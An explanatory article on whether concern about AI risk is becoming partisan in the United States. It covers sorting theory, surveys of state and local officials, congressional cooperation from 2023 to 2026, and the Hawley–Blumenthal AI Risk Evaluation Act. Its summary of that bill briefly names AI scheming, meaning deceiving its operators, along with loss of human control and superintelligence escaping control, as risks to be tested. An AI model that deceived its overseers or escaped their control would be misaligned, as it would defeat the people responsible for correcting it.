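# Partisan sorting and the bipartisan appeal of AI safety in the United States

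## Partisan sorting and the early bipartisan period on AI

AI safety is work and policy meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). In American politics, the term mainly concerns the most advanced models. Much of the worry is about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass harm, for example through weapons, large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. For several years, this worry was not tied to either party. Members of Congress from both parties held hearings on it, and Republican and Democratic leaders in the House of Representatives set up a joint task force on AI in 2024.

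By 2026 the parties' leaders had moved apart. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, an article for the news site Axios, described a Republican president, Donald Trump, who wanted to build faster, regulate less and beat China, and a Democratic Party that was alarmed but split over what to do. But Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator from Missouri, was investigating AI's "existential risk" at the same time, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the public radio network NPR, described a range of competing factions where a casual observer might see two sides. It is therefore unclear whether concern about AI is becoming specific to Democrats. Political scientists have watched other issues become partisan in this way, and they have separate terms for several things that "polarized" can mean.

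### Sorting, polarization and dislike

Partisan sorting happens when people's opinions on an issue line up more closely with their party, whether or not anyone's opinions become more extreme. Suppose a survey asks the same 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans at two points in time whether the government should require safety tests for the most advanced AI models.

| | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | All voters in favor | Gap between parties |
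|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0 points |
| Later | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 points |

National support for the tests has not changed, but a supporter is now twice as likely to be a Democrat as a Republican. A Republican politician who backs the tests used to agree with most of her party's voters and now disagrees with most of them.

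The table does not show how the voters became sorted. Perhaps 20 Democrats came to support the tests and 20 Republicans turned against them. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind, and 20 Republicans who supported the tests became Democrats while 20 Democrats who did not became Republicans. The Stanford political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, adds a slower process, in which older voters with mixed views die and younger ones with more consistent views replace them.

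Abortion is a real example of the same pattern. Fiorina used the General Social Survey, which since 1972 has asked Americans in which of six circumstances a woman should be able to get a legal abortion. The average answer stayed at about four of the six for four decades, but Democrats' and Republicans' answers began to diverge after 1992 and kept diverging.

Polarization is a widening distance between the positions of the two parties or their voters. Sorting can produce it, but the distance can also grow after sorting is complete. Suppose every Democrat wants mandatory testing and every Republican prefers voluntary testing. If Democrats then demand a ban on advanced models and Republicans demand an end to all testing, the parties are no more sorted than before, but they are further apart.

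Fiorina uses "polarization" more narrowly, to mean that the public loses its moderates. In his example, 300 people divide evenly among Democrats, independents and Republicans. The Democrats include 70 liberals and 30 conservatives, the Republicans are the reverse, and the independents are all moderates. If every moderate becomes a liberal or a conservative and joins a party, each party could grow to 150 members, with 105 liberals and 45 conservatives among the Democrats and the reverse among the Republicans. This is polarization without sorting, because the moderates are gone but the minority in each party is still 30 percent. If instead all the liberals become Democrats and all the conservatives become Republicans, while the 100 moderates remain independents, the result is sorting without polarization.

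Fiorina argues that both the American public and Congress have sorted, but that only Congress has lost its moderates. Abramowitz (2013) replied in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* that polarization reaches well beyond politicians and activists, and that divisions among ordinary voters are closely connected to those among their leaders. They disagree mostly about how far voters have moved. On either account, a steady national majority could support AI regulation even as the gap between the parties grows.

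Political scientists call dislike of the other party affective polarization. Partisans come to see the other side as selfish or closed-minded and avoid its company, whether or not the two sides disagree about policy. Mason (2015) distinguished this social polarization from polarization over issues, and argued that sorting has increased the social kind. The distinction matters for AI because two voters may both want safety tests and still distrust each other, and one of them may stop supporting the tests after learning who else supports them.

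### Four tests for an identity marker

A partisan identity marker is a position people hold, or read in others, as a sign of which party they belong to. Abortion and gun control work this way in the United States. For concern about AI risk to join them, four things would have to be true:

1. Party predicts opinion. Knowing how someone votes helps to guess what they think about AI risk.
2. The gap between the parties is wider among people who follow politics than among people who do not.
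3. Opinions move when party leaders change sides.
4. People infer party from a stance on AI. On hearing that a stranger fears an AI catastrophe, they think they know how the stranger votes.

Differences in opinion between the parties are easy to measure but probably also easy to misread, because they may reflect education or work rather than party. *The Politics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported using AI frequently in the first quarter of 2026. The gap became statistically insignificant once the researchers accounted for education, and it reversed when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, because Democrats more often held jobs where people use AI. These factors did not explain the difference in how likely people thought AI was to displace them from their jobs. Still, a poll that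 does not adjust for education and work is weak evidence about the effect of party itself.

A partisan gap in views of AI companies also need not mean a gap in concern about catastrophic risk. The Washington Times (2026) reported on the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of companies' reputations, in which Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally in 2024 and very differently two years later. Someone can dislike a company for its prices or politics without thinking about catastrophic risk, or admire the company and still fear catastrophe.

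Comparing attentive with inattentive voters helps show why a partisan gap exists, because people can adopt their party's line only if they have heard it. If Democrats and Republicans differed on AI only because their daily lives differ, those who ignore politics should differ about as much as those who follow it. Attentive voters also tend to have more education, so this comparison needs the same adjustments. Fiorina reports that on other issues sorting rises with political involvement and is furthest along among politicians and activists. He also finds that the political class sorts first and the public sorts later, sometimes much later. Delegates to the parties' national conventions had begun to diverge on abortion before *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and ordinary partisans took nearly two decades to follow. If sorting on AI takes as long, a small gap among voters in 2026 is weak evidence that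 the issue will stay bipartisan.

Agreement between leaders and voters does not show who is following whom. The best evidence would come from interviewing the same people before and after a leader reverses position, or from an experiment that randomly varies which politician endorses a policy. On most issues, according to Fiorina, people who disagree with their party change their views more often than they change parties, as one would expect if voters follow leaders. He notes one study that found the opposite for abortion.

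A few politicians have already broken with their party on AI. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for a Michigan Senate seat and an ally of Trump, said in September 2026 that a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had convinced him that "we must slow down development." Researchers would learn far more about how firmly Republican voters hold their views on AI if Trump changed his mind than they can from one Senate candidate.

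When people guess someone's party from a stance on an issue, their perception can run ahead of the actual partisan divide or lag behind it. In Stanford News Service's *Party sorting to blame for political stalemate, says Stanford political scientist* (2020), Fiorina said that one issue position now lets you guess a person's party more accurately than it did a generation ago. Researchers can measure whether people make such guesses about AI by describing an invented person, varying only that person's view of AI, and asking which party he or she supports. This test comes closest to the definition of a marker. A gap in opinion between the parties is enough to establish sorting, but once people associate a warning about AI with Democrats, Republicans' dislike of Democrats can extend to the warning, and they may not consider the argument.

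AI could pass all four tests quickly, though there is also some reason to think it will not. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that partisans have sorted by whole policy domains more than issue by issue. If voters come to see AI as a matter of government regulation of business, they will already be divided on it by party. Kyle Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, argues that AI cuts across the existing political divide, which by 2016 separated educated cosmopolitans from populists. On that view, both coalitions contain people who want to restrain AI and people who do not.

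### The bipartisan years

Congress first took up AI through small, informal groups. A Democrat and a Republican founded the House AI Caucus in 2017, and another bipartisan pair founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019. Caucus members meet, invite experts and try to learn the subject, but the caucuses have no power over legislation.

Interest jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, worked closely with Hawley, its senior Republican. That July the subcommittee heard Amodei and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warn of severe risks. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, convened a series of closed forums with two Republican senators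 and another Democrat, and in May 2024 the four published a "roadmap" for AI policy.

Members of Congress remember the early discussions of AI fondly. In 2026, Anusha Mathur of the Washington news site NOTUS described them as a rare bright spot in a bitterly divided Congress. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who arrived in 2023, told her that Nancy Pelosi, the departing Speaker, had called AI the most important issue Congress would face.

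The House task force was the most formal product of the period. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced it in February 2024 and appointed twelve members each. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The 24 members, listed in Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on the left of the Democratic Party, to firm conservatives such as Michael Cloud of Texas. After most of a year of consultation, they delivered a 253-page report in December 2024. NOTUS reports 85 recommendations, while CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), a summary from an association of computing researchers, reports 89, along with 66 findings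 in 15 chapters. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, recalled it as "a really fun experience" and said all 24 members put their names to the ideas.

Republicans and Democrats did work together on AI in 2023 and 2024, but they had not yet tested that cooperation on binding rules for AI companies. The task force's principles included both promoting innovation and protecting against risk. It could endorse both in a report without deciding which should give way when they conflict, but legislators writing a bill usually have to choose. The two leaders' statements on the day of release already leaned in different directions. Johnson spoke mainly of American leadership and the benefits of the technology, while Jeffries spoke mainly of guardrails to stop "bad actors" from exploiting it. Lieu called the report "only the first step."

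Magaziner told NOTUS that much of the early bipartisan work on AI "ground to a halt," and he blamed Trump's decision to take a hands-off approach at the start of his second term. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, said that Democrats want heavier regulation and that he wants a more permissive environment. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Lieu was sitting on a panel of only House Democrats, which was choosing AI policies to pursue if the party won the midterm elections.

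### Turning points, January 2025 to December 2026

Support from both parties matters because a bare majority in Congress is often not enough to make a law. Under the Senate's filibuster rule, a minority can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. If the president vetoes a bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him, which nearly always requires votes from his own party. Basu judged in September 2026 that lobbying and public pressure might make narrow bipartisan measures possible, such as a plan by the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks, but that any meaningful regulation would still have to get past Trump's veto.

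- January 2025: Trump takes office and revokes the main executive order on AI of his predecessor, Joe Biden.
- July 2025: the Senate votes 99–1 against a ten-year block on most state and local AI regulation.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- May 2026: the Axios Harris poll shows a wide party gap in views of AI companies, as The Washington Times reports.
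- June 2026: a leading House Democrat undercuts a bipartisan draft plan for federal AI rules, according to Roll Call.
- Early September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a ban on superintelligence.
- September 12, 2026: Amodei's call to slow the AI race is in the news, and heads of rival labs soon join it.
- September 13, 2026: Trump dismisses the warnings; Johnson rejects an emergency moratorium but asks for a summit, Basu reports.
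- September 15, 2026: Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their AI bill, reports Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
- September 29, 2026: Senate talks between the parties have stalled, report Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers; Trump promises vetoes but also cooperation, reports Landers (2026), in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*.
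- December 4, 2026: Democrats' plans for AI make national news in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

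## How new issues become partisan

Few Americans have studied how to regulate AI companies, but most will answer a pollster's question about it, and many take their answer from politicians they trust. An elite cue is a signal from a party's leaders to its voters about which side to take. The political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, gives a standard account of how these cues work.

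### From leaders to voters

Zaller's model has three steps: receive, accept and sample. People receive more political messages if they follow politics. They accept or reject each message largely according to who sent it, so a Democrat tends to discount what a Republican senator says. When a pollster calls, they answer with whatever comes to mind from the messages they have accepted. If a voter has heard nothing about AI from her own party, her answer may depend on her job or on a news story she read that morning.

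*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) illustrates the result with a 2008 survey of registered voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of those who did not want the taxes. Taxes and abortion have no obvious logical connection, and Zaller suspects that many people adopt a package of opinions put together by their party's leaders. He concedes that a survey taken at one moment cannot prove this, since informed people might reason their way to the same combinations.

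Better evidence comes from the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that presidents and presidential candidates can persuade their own voters to adopt their positions on major issues. Lenz also found that these voters give the adopted positions little weight when they choose a candidate. A party gap on AI could therefore show up clearly in polls and still change few votes.

Zaller now thinks his book overstated the power of leaders. Politicians often guess what voters would punish and act on that guess. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy believed that voters would remove him from office if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls at the time did not show that the public was deeply committed to preventing this. New party positions also tend to start with interest groups and activists, who want a particular policy and help to choose a party's nominees. A party leader who takes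 a position on AI may therefore be responding to donors, activists or fear of the voters.

Another shortcut for voters is issue ownership, a lasting public belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Neither party owns a new issue, but if politicians attach it to an old one, such as racial discrimination or business regulation, voters and legislators already know which side their party is on.

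Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, worked out how an issue can pass from leaders to voters and change both parties for good. They called the process issue evolution and gave it an order:

1. Politicians take new positions, which show up in how they vote in Congress.
2. The public notices that the parties now differ.
3. People come to care about the difference, and it changes how warmly they feel toward each party.
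4. Voters' opinions on the issue line up with their party, partly because some people switch and partly because new voters replace old ones.

They studied racial desegregation. In the late 1940s, Republicans in Congress voted more liberally on it than Democrats, who were disproportionately southern. The parties' positions in the Senate shifted sharply in 1959 and again in 1965, and by 1980 the Democrats were the more liberal party on the issue. Most voters could not tell the parties apart on race until shortly before the 1964 election. In 1960, respondents to a national survey were asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing; 22.7% said the Democrats, 21.3% said the Republicans, and 55.9% saw no difference. Racial liberals and racial conservatives also liked the two parties about equally in 1956 and 1960, and their feelings diverged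 only after 1964.

Most issues never evolve in the sense Carmines and Stimson describe. They suppose that voters fairly often divide by party over a new issue, and that the division often fades as quickly as it came. A burst of partisan argument about AI in one election season would not show that the issue had evolved.

Other political scientists doubt that leaders always go first. Saunders and his colleague Alan Abramowitz have argued since 1998 that much of the sorting came from voters moving to the party that matched their views once its leaders had made the choice clear. Neil O'Brian said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that some opinions already clustered together among the public before politicians took consistently opposed positions. Both sides can accept Levendusky's (2010) finding that ordinary voters' opinions become more consistent with one another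 when leaders polarize.

If voters mostly follow party leaders, a reversal by Trump on AI would lead many Republicans to change their views too. If they mostly sort themselves by what they already believe, a Republican who distrusts large corporations will keep worrying about AI companies whatever the president says.

### What state legislators thought before ChatGPT

The closest study of how this happens with AI comes from the states. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, an article for the journal *Policy & Internet*, combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of four laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can trigger a partisan fight over a new issue:

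- **Problem definitions:** what legislators say is wrong. "Nobody can see how this software works" and "this software discriminates by race" may describe the same product, but the second puts legislators into an argument they have had many times.
- **Policy tools:** what the law would make people do. Telling a job applicant that AI will review an interview is a light requirement, while a new regulator with inspectors is a heavy one.
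- **Stakeholders:** who turns up to testify. Civil rights groups and business associations bring party associations with them, and professors often do not.
- **Policy area:** where the issue lands. Criminal justice, insurance and education each have their own experts, lobbyists and customary solutions, which political scientists call a policy subsystem.

AI touches many policy areas, so advocates have some choice about which one a bill falls under. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for framing an issue, choosing a remedy and recruiting witnesses so that a bill lands in the policy area where it has the best chance. The better-known tactic of venue shopping means choosing among institutions, such as a court instead of a legislature. In subsystem shopping, advocates can stay in the same legislature and change what the bill is about.

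For the survey, the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. By early 2022, 129 offices in 44 states had responded, a rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so one Democrat changing an answer would move the party's figure by more than two percentage points.

| Share of state legislators who said that... | Democrats | Republicans |
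|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| They would support legislation on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in product and news recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police prediction of crime | 51% | 18% |
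| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Legislators in both parties were worried about AI, and 65% of the sample wanted to start regulating it right away, with no significant difference by party. They disagreed about how to regulate it. Most Republicans preferred that government monitor AI and offer incentives, and Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own expertise. The parties were also far apart on police and military use of AI, having disagreed about policing and the military long before AI. They gave nearly the same answers on self-driving cars, an issue not associated with either party.

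Republicans and Democrats also disagreed about which groups policymakers should listen to most. When asked to rank seven groups, Republicans placed private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. The two parties ranked academics about equally on narrow questions, such as the ethics of AI or its effect on national security.

The researchers then looked for underlying patterns in how 91 of the legislators had answered 12 questions. The strongest pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, separated legislators who were enthusiastic about innovation from those who were concerned about ethics and supported regulation. Party had little to do with this pattern but was part of a second one, which accounted for 21%. In early 2022, then, knowing a legislator's party did little to help predict how they weighed innovation against risk.

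### One bill, from hearing to vote

Idaho's House Bill 118 of 2019 shows how legislators can avoid a partisan fight. Some courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill, sponsored by Republican representative Greg Chaney, originally required proof that such tools were free of bias, and it gave the public a right to see how they worked.

Bail insurers, who make money when defendants have to post bail, were behind the bill. They stood to lose business if risk assessment software let more people go home without posting bail. Jeff Clayton, who ran the insurers' trade group, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft the bill and testified for it.

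At the House committee hearing, supporters argued that the software let racial bias into the courts, but the argument was poorly received. Representative Hartgen objected that the tools did not consider race or nationality. Mark Manweiler, speaking for Idaho's criminal defense attorneys, said the existing bail system was the real injustice because it favored people with money, and he called the bill a "solution in search of a problem."

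Chaney and Clayton changed their argument. Chaney now said the main problem was that nobody could know how much weight the software gave to each factor. Clayton told the committee that the bill's main purpose was transparency, whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union brought up a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The case interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it was about government using software on citizens and had nothing to do with crime.

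The bill narrowly passed committee. Chaney then agreed to remove the requirement to prove that the tools were free of bias. The amended bill still gave the public access to the documents behind the software, with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's heavily Republican legislature passed it unanimously.

All four triggers are visible here. The sponsor replaced a divisive problem with a neutral one and a demanding policy tool with a mild one. An established industry reassured Republicans, and the Medicaid story moved the bill out of criminal justice. But to win unanimous support, the bill's supporters gave up the provision that would have put the heaviest burden on the software's makers. Advocates of AI safety could face the same kind of choice if they had to decide between requiring a company to prove that a model is safe and requiring it to publish what it knows about the model.

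### When the parties did divide

A 2019 Illinois law, supported by both parties, required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess recorded job interviews. Two years later, an amendment added a heavier requirement. Companies that relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person had to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A small bloc of Republicans in each chamber voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions and a Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water."

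In Colorado, by contrast, a party-line vote on regulating algorithms was followed by a bipartisan one. The first, in 2021, passed a law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. A year later the state restricted facial recognition in public schools and law enforcement, with votes from some of the Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill. Six academics supported the restrictions, and the only two witnesses against them came from a security trade association and Clearview AI, which sells the technology. A representative of the state's police chiefs wanted a pause on new purchases until there were clear rules.

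The Colorado comparison holds the state nearly constant, but the two bills differed in almost every other way. One regulated private companies and the other public agencies, and they involved different problems, witnesses and policy areas. Jacobson and colleagues can show that the triggers were present in the fights and mostly absent from the agreements. With four cases, they cannot determine which trigger mattered most, or whether Republicans just object less to regulating public agencies than private companies.

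They also warn that some of the agreement may have been superficial. A Republican might vote for a notice requirement because it implicitly approves the use of AI in hiring and heads off stricter rules, while a Democrat might vote for it as a first step toward those rules. Their agreement ends when someone proposes the next step, as in Illinois. Agreement on the 2024 House task force report, which endorsed both innovation and protection without ranking them, may have rested on a similar misunderstanding.

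The researchers studied only bills that became law, so their sample excludes any that failed because of partisanship. Both the survey and the laws date from before ChatGPT, when companies that develop AI had barely begun to lobby in the states. None of the four laws concerned catastrophic risk. Applying the findings to AI safety therefore takes some guesswork. Loss of control over an AI system is a new problem that neither party is associated with, and many of the people who warn about it are academics, which should help it attract support from both parties. But mandatory testing by a federal agency is the kind of tool that divided legislators most. The 36-point gap on autonomous weapons also suggests that military uses have partisan associations of their own, which could complicate efforts to win over Republicans by presenting AI as a matter of national security.

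### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

A second survey of officials continued after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022, and another 504 in 2023, whether government should regulate AI.

| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
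|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 points |
| Gap between the parties | 32 points | 16 points | −16 points |

Overall support rose by a statistically significant amount, and the gap between the parties appeared to halve in a year. The difference between the parties' rates of change was not statistically significant, however, so both could have moved by the same amount. Hatz and colleagues interviewed different people each time, so they cannot say whether any individual changed their mind. Support rose only on the general question. Support for specific policies did not change significantly, and Republicans remained less favorable than Democrats to rules meant to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair.

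Even so, the survey is evidence against the idea that Republicans were bound to resist AI regulation. In mid-2023, two-thirds of the Republican officials surveyed wanted government to step in. They had just seen a striking new technology, and no Republican president was telling them that regulation would let China take the lead. Some of that support may have disappeared after Trump began making that argument in his second term. A third round of the survey would help show how much.

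Among the local officials, as among the state legislators, Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI, good and bad, and differed mainly over what government should do about them. Hatz and colleagues worry that this agreement may not last, because research on other polarized issues suggests that people come to rely less on the arguments and more on their party.

### Will AI join the old division or cut across it?

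Saunders expects voters to fit AI into the loyalties they already have. In January 2026 he wrote that "AI will sort into partisan politics the same way trade and immigration did." By his account, politicians channeled both of those issues through the existing coalitions, and neither issue created new parties.

In *Comments on Kyle Saunders*, the economist Arnold Kling goes further, arguing that only the college-educated core of the Democratic Party feels strongly about AI, because AI threatens the value of a degree. He expects hostility to AI to become a cause of the activist left, alongside opposition to Trump and to immigration enforcement, while most Republicans remain indifferent. He predicts that by 2028 anyone who speaks up for AI at the Democratic convention "will be booed out of the hall," while Republicans at their convention would listen politely to either side.

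Saunders weakens Kling's explanation in a reply, *AIPolitics 19*, by pointing out that older, white Democrats are the most hostile to AI, and that younger Democrats with more education, whose degrees AI arguably threatens most, are slightly friendlier. Some of the hostility may be dislike of the people Democrats associate with AI, such as Elon Musk.

The rival prediction is that AI will divide both parties. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026), thinks the argument over AI is better understood as populists against institutionalists than as humans against machines. Populists on the left and right could then be on the same side.

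Saunders thinks AI already divides donors, officials and policy experts in ways that cut across the parties. Bernie Sanders and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman disagree sharply about it, and Sanders has more in common on the subject with some populist Republicans. Saunders sees no such division yet among ordinary voters, but he names two events that could create one. Unemployment might rise by about two points with AI clearly to blame, which he thinks would anger Democrats first. Alternatively, anger over data centers, which use a great deal of electricity and water, might keep spreading through rural and Republican areas. Festus, Missouri, has already voted out half its city council over a data center.

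Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also expects job losses from AI to put more pressure on Democrats than on Republicans. In *AI & Jobs*, he writes that Republicans could dismiss the losses as a problem for professionals in blue cities and point to new blue-collar work building AI infrastructure. If he is right, the same economic shock would push the parties apart, and AI would become an issue that splits along existing party lines.

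Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between the predictions:

| Evidence | If AI joins the existing party division | If AI cuts across both parties |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' other opinions | Views on AI increasingly match views on taxes, climate and guns | Views on AI match distrust of large companies in both parties |
| Disagreement within parties | Shrinks, first among people who follow politics | Persists, even among people who follow politics |
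| Votes in Congress | Mostly party against party | Members of both parties on each side, repeatedly |
| Primary elections | Candidates in each party mostly agree on AI | Candidates in both parties run against each other over AI |
| After a surge in job losses or data center protests | Voters blame the other party | Voters turn on leaders of their own party |

One party may polarize on an issue before the other does. Schmidt and colleagues found that Republicans polarized early and thoroughly on race, while the largest group of Democrats stayed neutral or even conservative until recently. If AI follows that pattern with the parties reversed, Democrats could unite against the industry while Republicans remained divided. Party averages would show a growing gap but hide the division among Republicans, so pollsters would also need to report how much opinion varies within each party.

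Pollsters could easily repeat Carmines and Stimson's old question for AI by asking which party is more worried about an AI catastrophe and tracking the share of respondents who see no difference. If that share is large, AI is probably still at an early stage of becoming partisan, however much politicians disagree.

As an issue becomes partisan, public opinion may also start to react differently to new laws. On many issues opinion works like a thermostat, with people wanting less regulation after government adds some and more after government takes it away. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) found in *Beyond the Thermostat* that this pattern holds on issues where the parties regularly oppose each other and breaks down on nonpartisan ones. Rising support for AI rules under a president who opposes them would fit this pattern, but it could also reflect alarm at what the technology can do.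 A better test would be whether support for more rules fell after Congress passed a strong law.

Some of the gap in 2026 may reflect who was in office. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how politicians in 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, hypothesizes that governing parties will talk more about AI's opportunities than opposition parties do, because they want to present AI as something they can manage. Republicans held the White House and Congress as their leaders grew more enthusiastic about AI. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028 and the parties then swap attitudes toward AI, that would suggest that holding office mattered more than ideology.

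## Bills, votes and stated positions in Congress

Carmines and Stimson looked in congressional votes for the first signs that an issue was becoming partisan. Members of Congress have cast very few votes on AI safety, so most of the evidence about their views comes from the bills they sponsor and their public statements. Some of the toughest AI bills have a Republican sponsor, but most Republicans who have taken a position on AI want the government to leave the industry alone.

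### Hawley and Blumenthal since 2023

After their 2023 hearings, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for an AI law that September. Congress never voted on the framework, which would have required companies that build advanced general-purpose models to get a license from an independent body and allowed people harmed by AI to sue the companies responsible.

The two senators also wanted to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass a bill to do this by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it.

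They kept proposing AI bills in Trump's second term. A July 2025 bill would let people sue AI companies that train models on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent, and an October bill would keep AI companion chatbots away from minors. Between those two, they proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the bill that deals most directly with catastrophic risk.

Hawley also introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 with Dick Durbin of Illinois, then the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate. The bill would treat an AI system as a product, so that someone injured by a defective design or a missing warning could sue the developer, much as a driver can sue the maker of a faulty car. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue as well. Conservatives may find a liability law easier to support because it needs no new regulator, but Republicans have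 spent decades trying to limit lawsuits against businesses.

### What the Risk Evaluation Act would do

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Senate bill S. 2938, would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold can miss powerful models. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it.

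The bill requires developers of these systems to take part in a federal evaluation program and to hand over whatever the secretary requests to run the program, including the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Both duties begin as soon as a company takes steps to start a training run. Companies guard weights closely because anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.

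Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting both duties. Deploying means selling or releasing the system, or otherwise giving outsiders access to it, and includes publishing an open-source model. A company that used a model only on its own premises would not be deploying it. The fine for breaking any of these rules is at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

The bar on deployment is weaker than it sounds, because the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. A company could take part, learn from the government's report that its model was dangerous, and release the model anyway. The 2023 framework, by contrast, would have required a license.

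The Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up the program. Its staff would run classified tests, with teams of experts attacking each model as a skilled criminal or foreign agent might, and would bring in outside assessors where feasible. They would be estimating how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident," a term that covers:

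- loss of human control;
- use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- scheming, meaning that an AI system deceives the people who run it;
- serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labor market.

The last item has little to do with catastrophe in the usual sense, but it gives civil libertarians and senators worried about jobs a reason to support the bill. The definition of loss of control is also broad enough to include any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which could describe an ordinary software fault.

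The most radical clause in the bill, whose backers include a conservative Republican, concerns superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can work on its own for long stretches, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. If such a system seems likely to arise, the program must draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization."

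Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The secretary would then update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Hawley and Blumenthal moved from demanding licenses in 2023 to demanding tests and advice on whether to require licenses. Chaney made a similar retreat in Idaho when he dropped the requirement to prove fairness but kept the one for public access. But critics can reasonably doubt that the testing program would stay modest. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog that follows federal security legislation, called its combination of compulsory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation.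 Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports a milder description from Hawley, who said in September 2026 that the Trump administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it."

### A bill without a hearing

S. 2938 was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day Hawley introduced it. Legisletter's bill tracker page, *S. 2938*, lists that referral as the latest action. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News wrote in *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) that her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition could still stop it.

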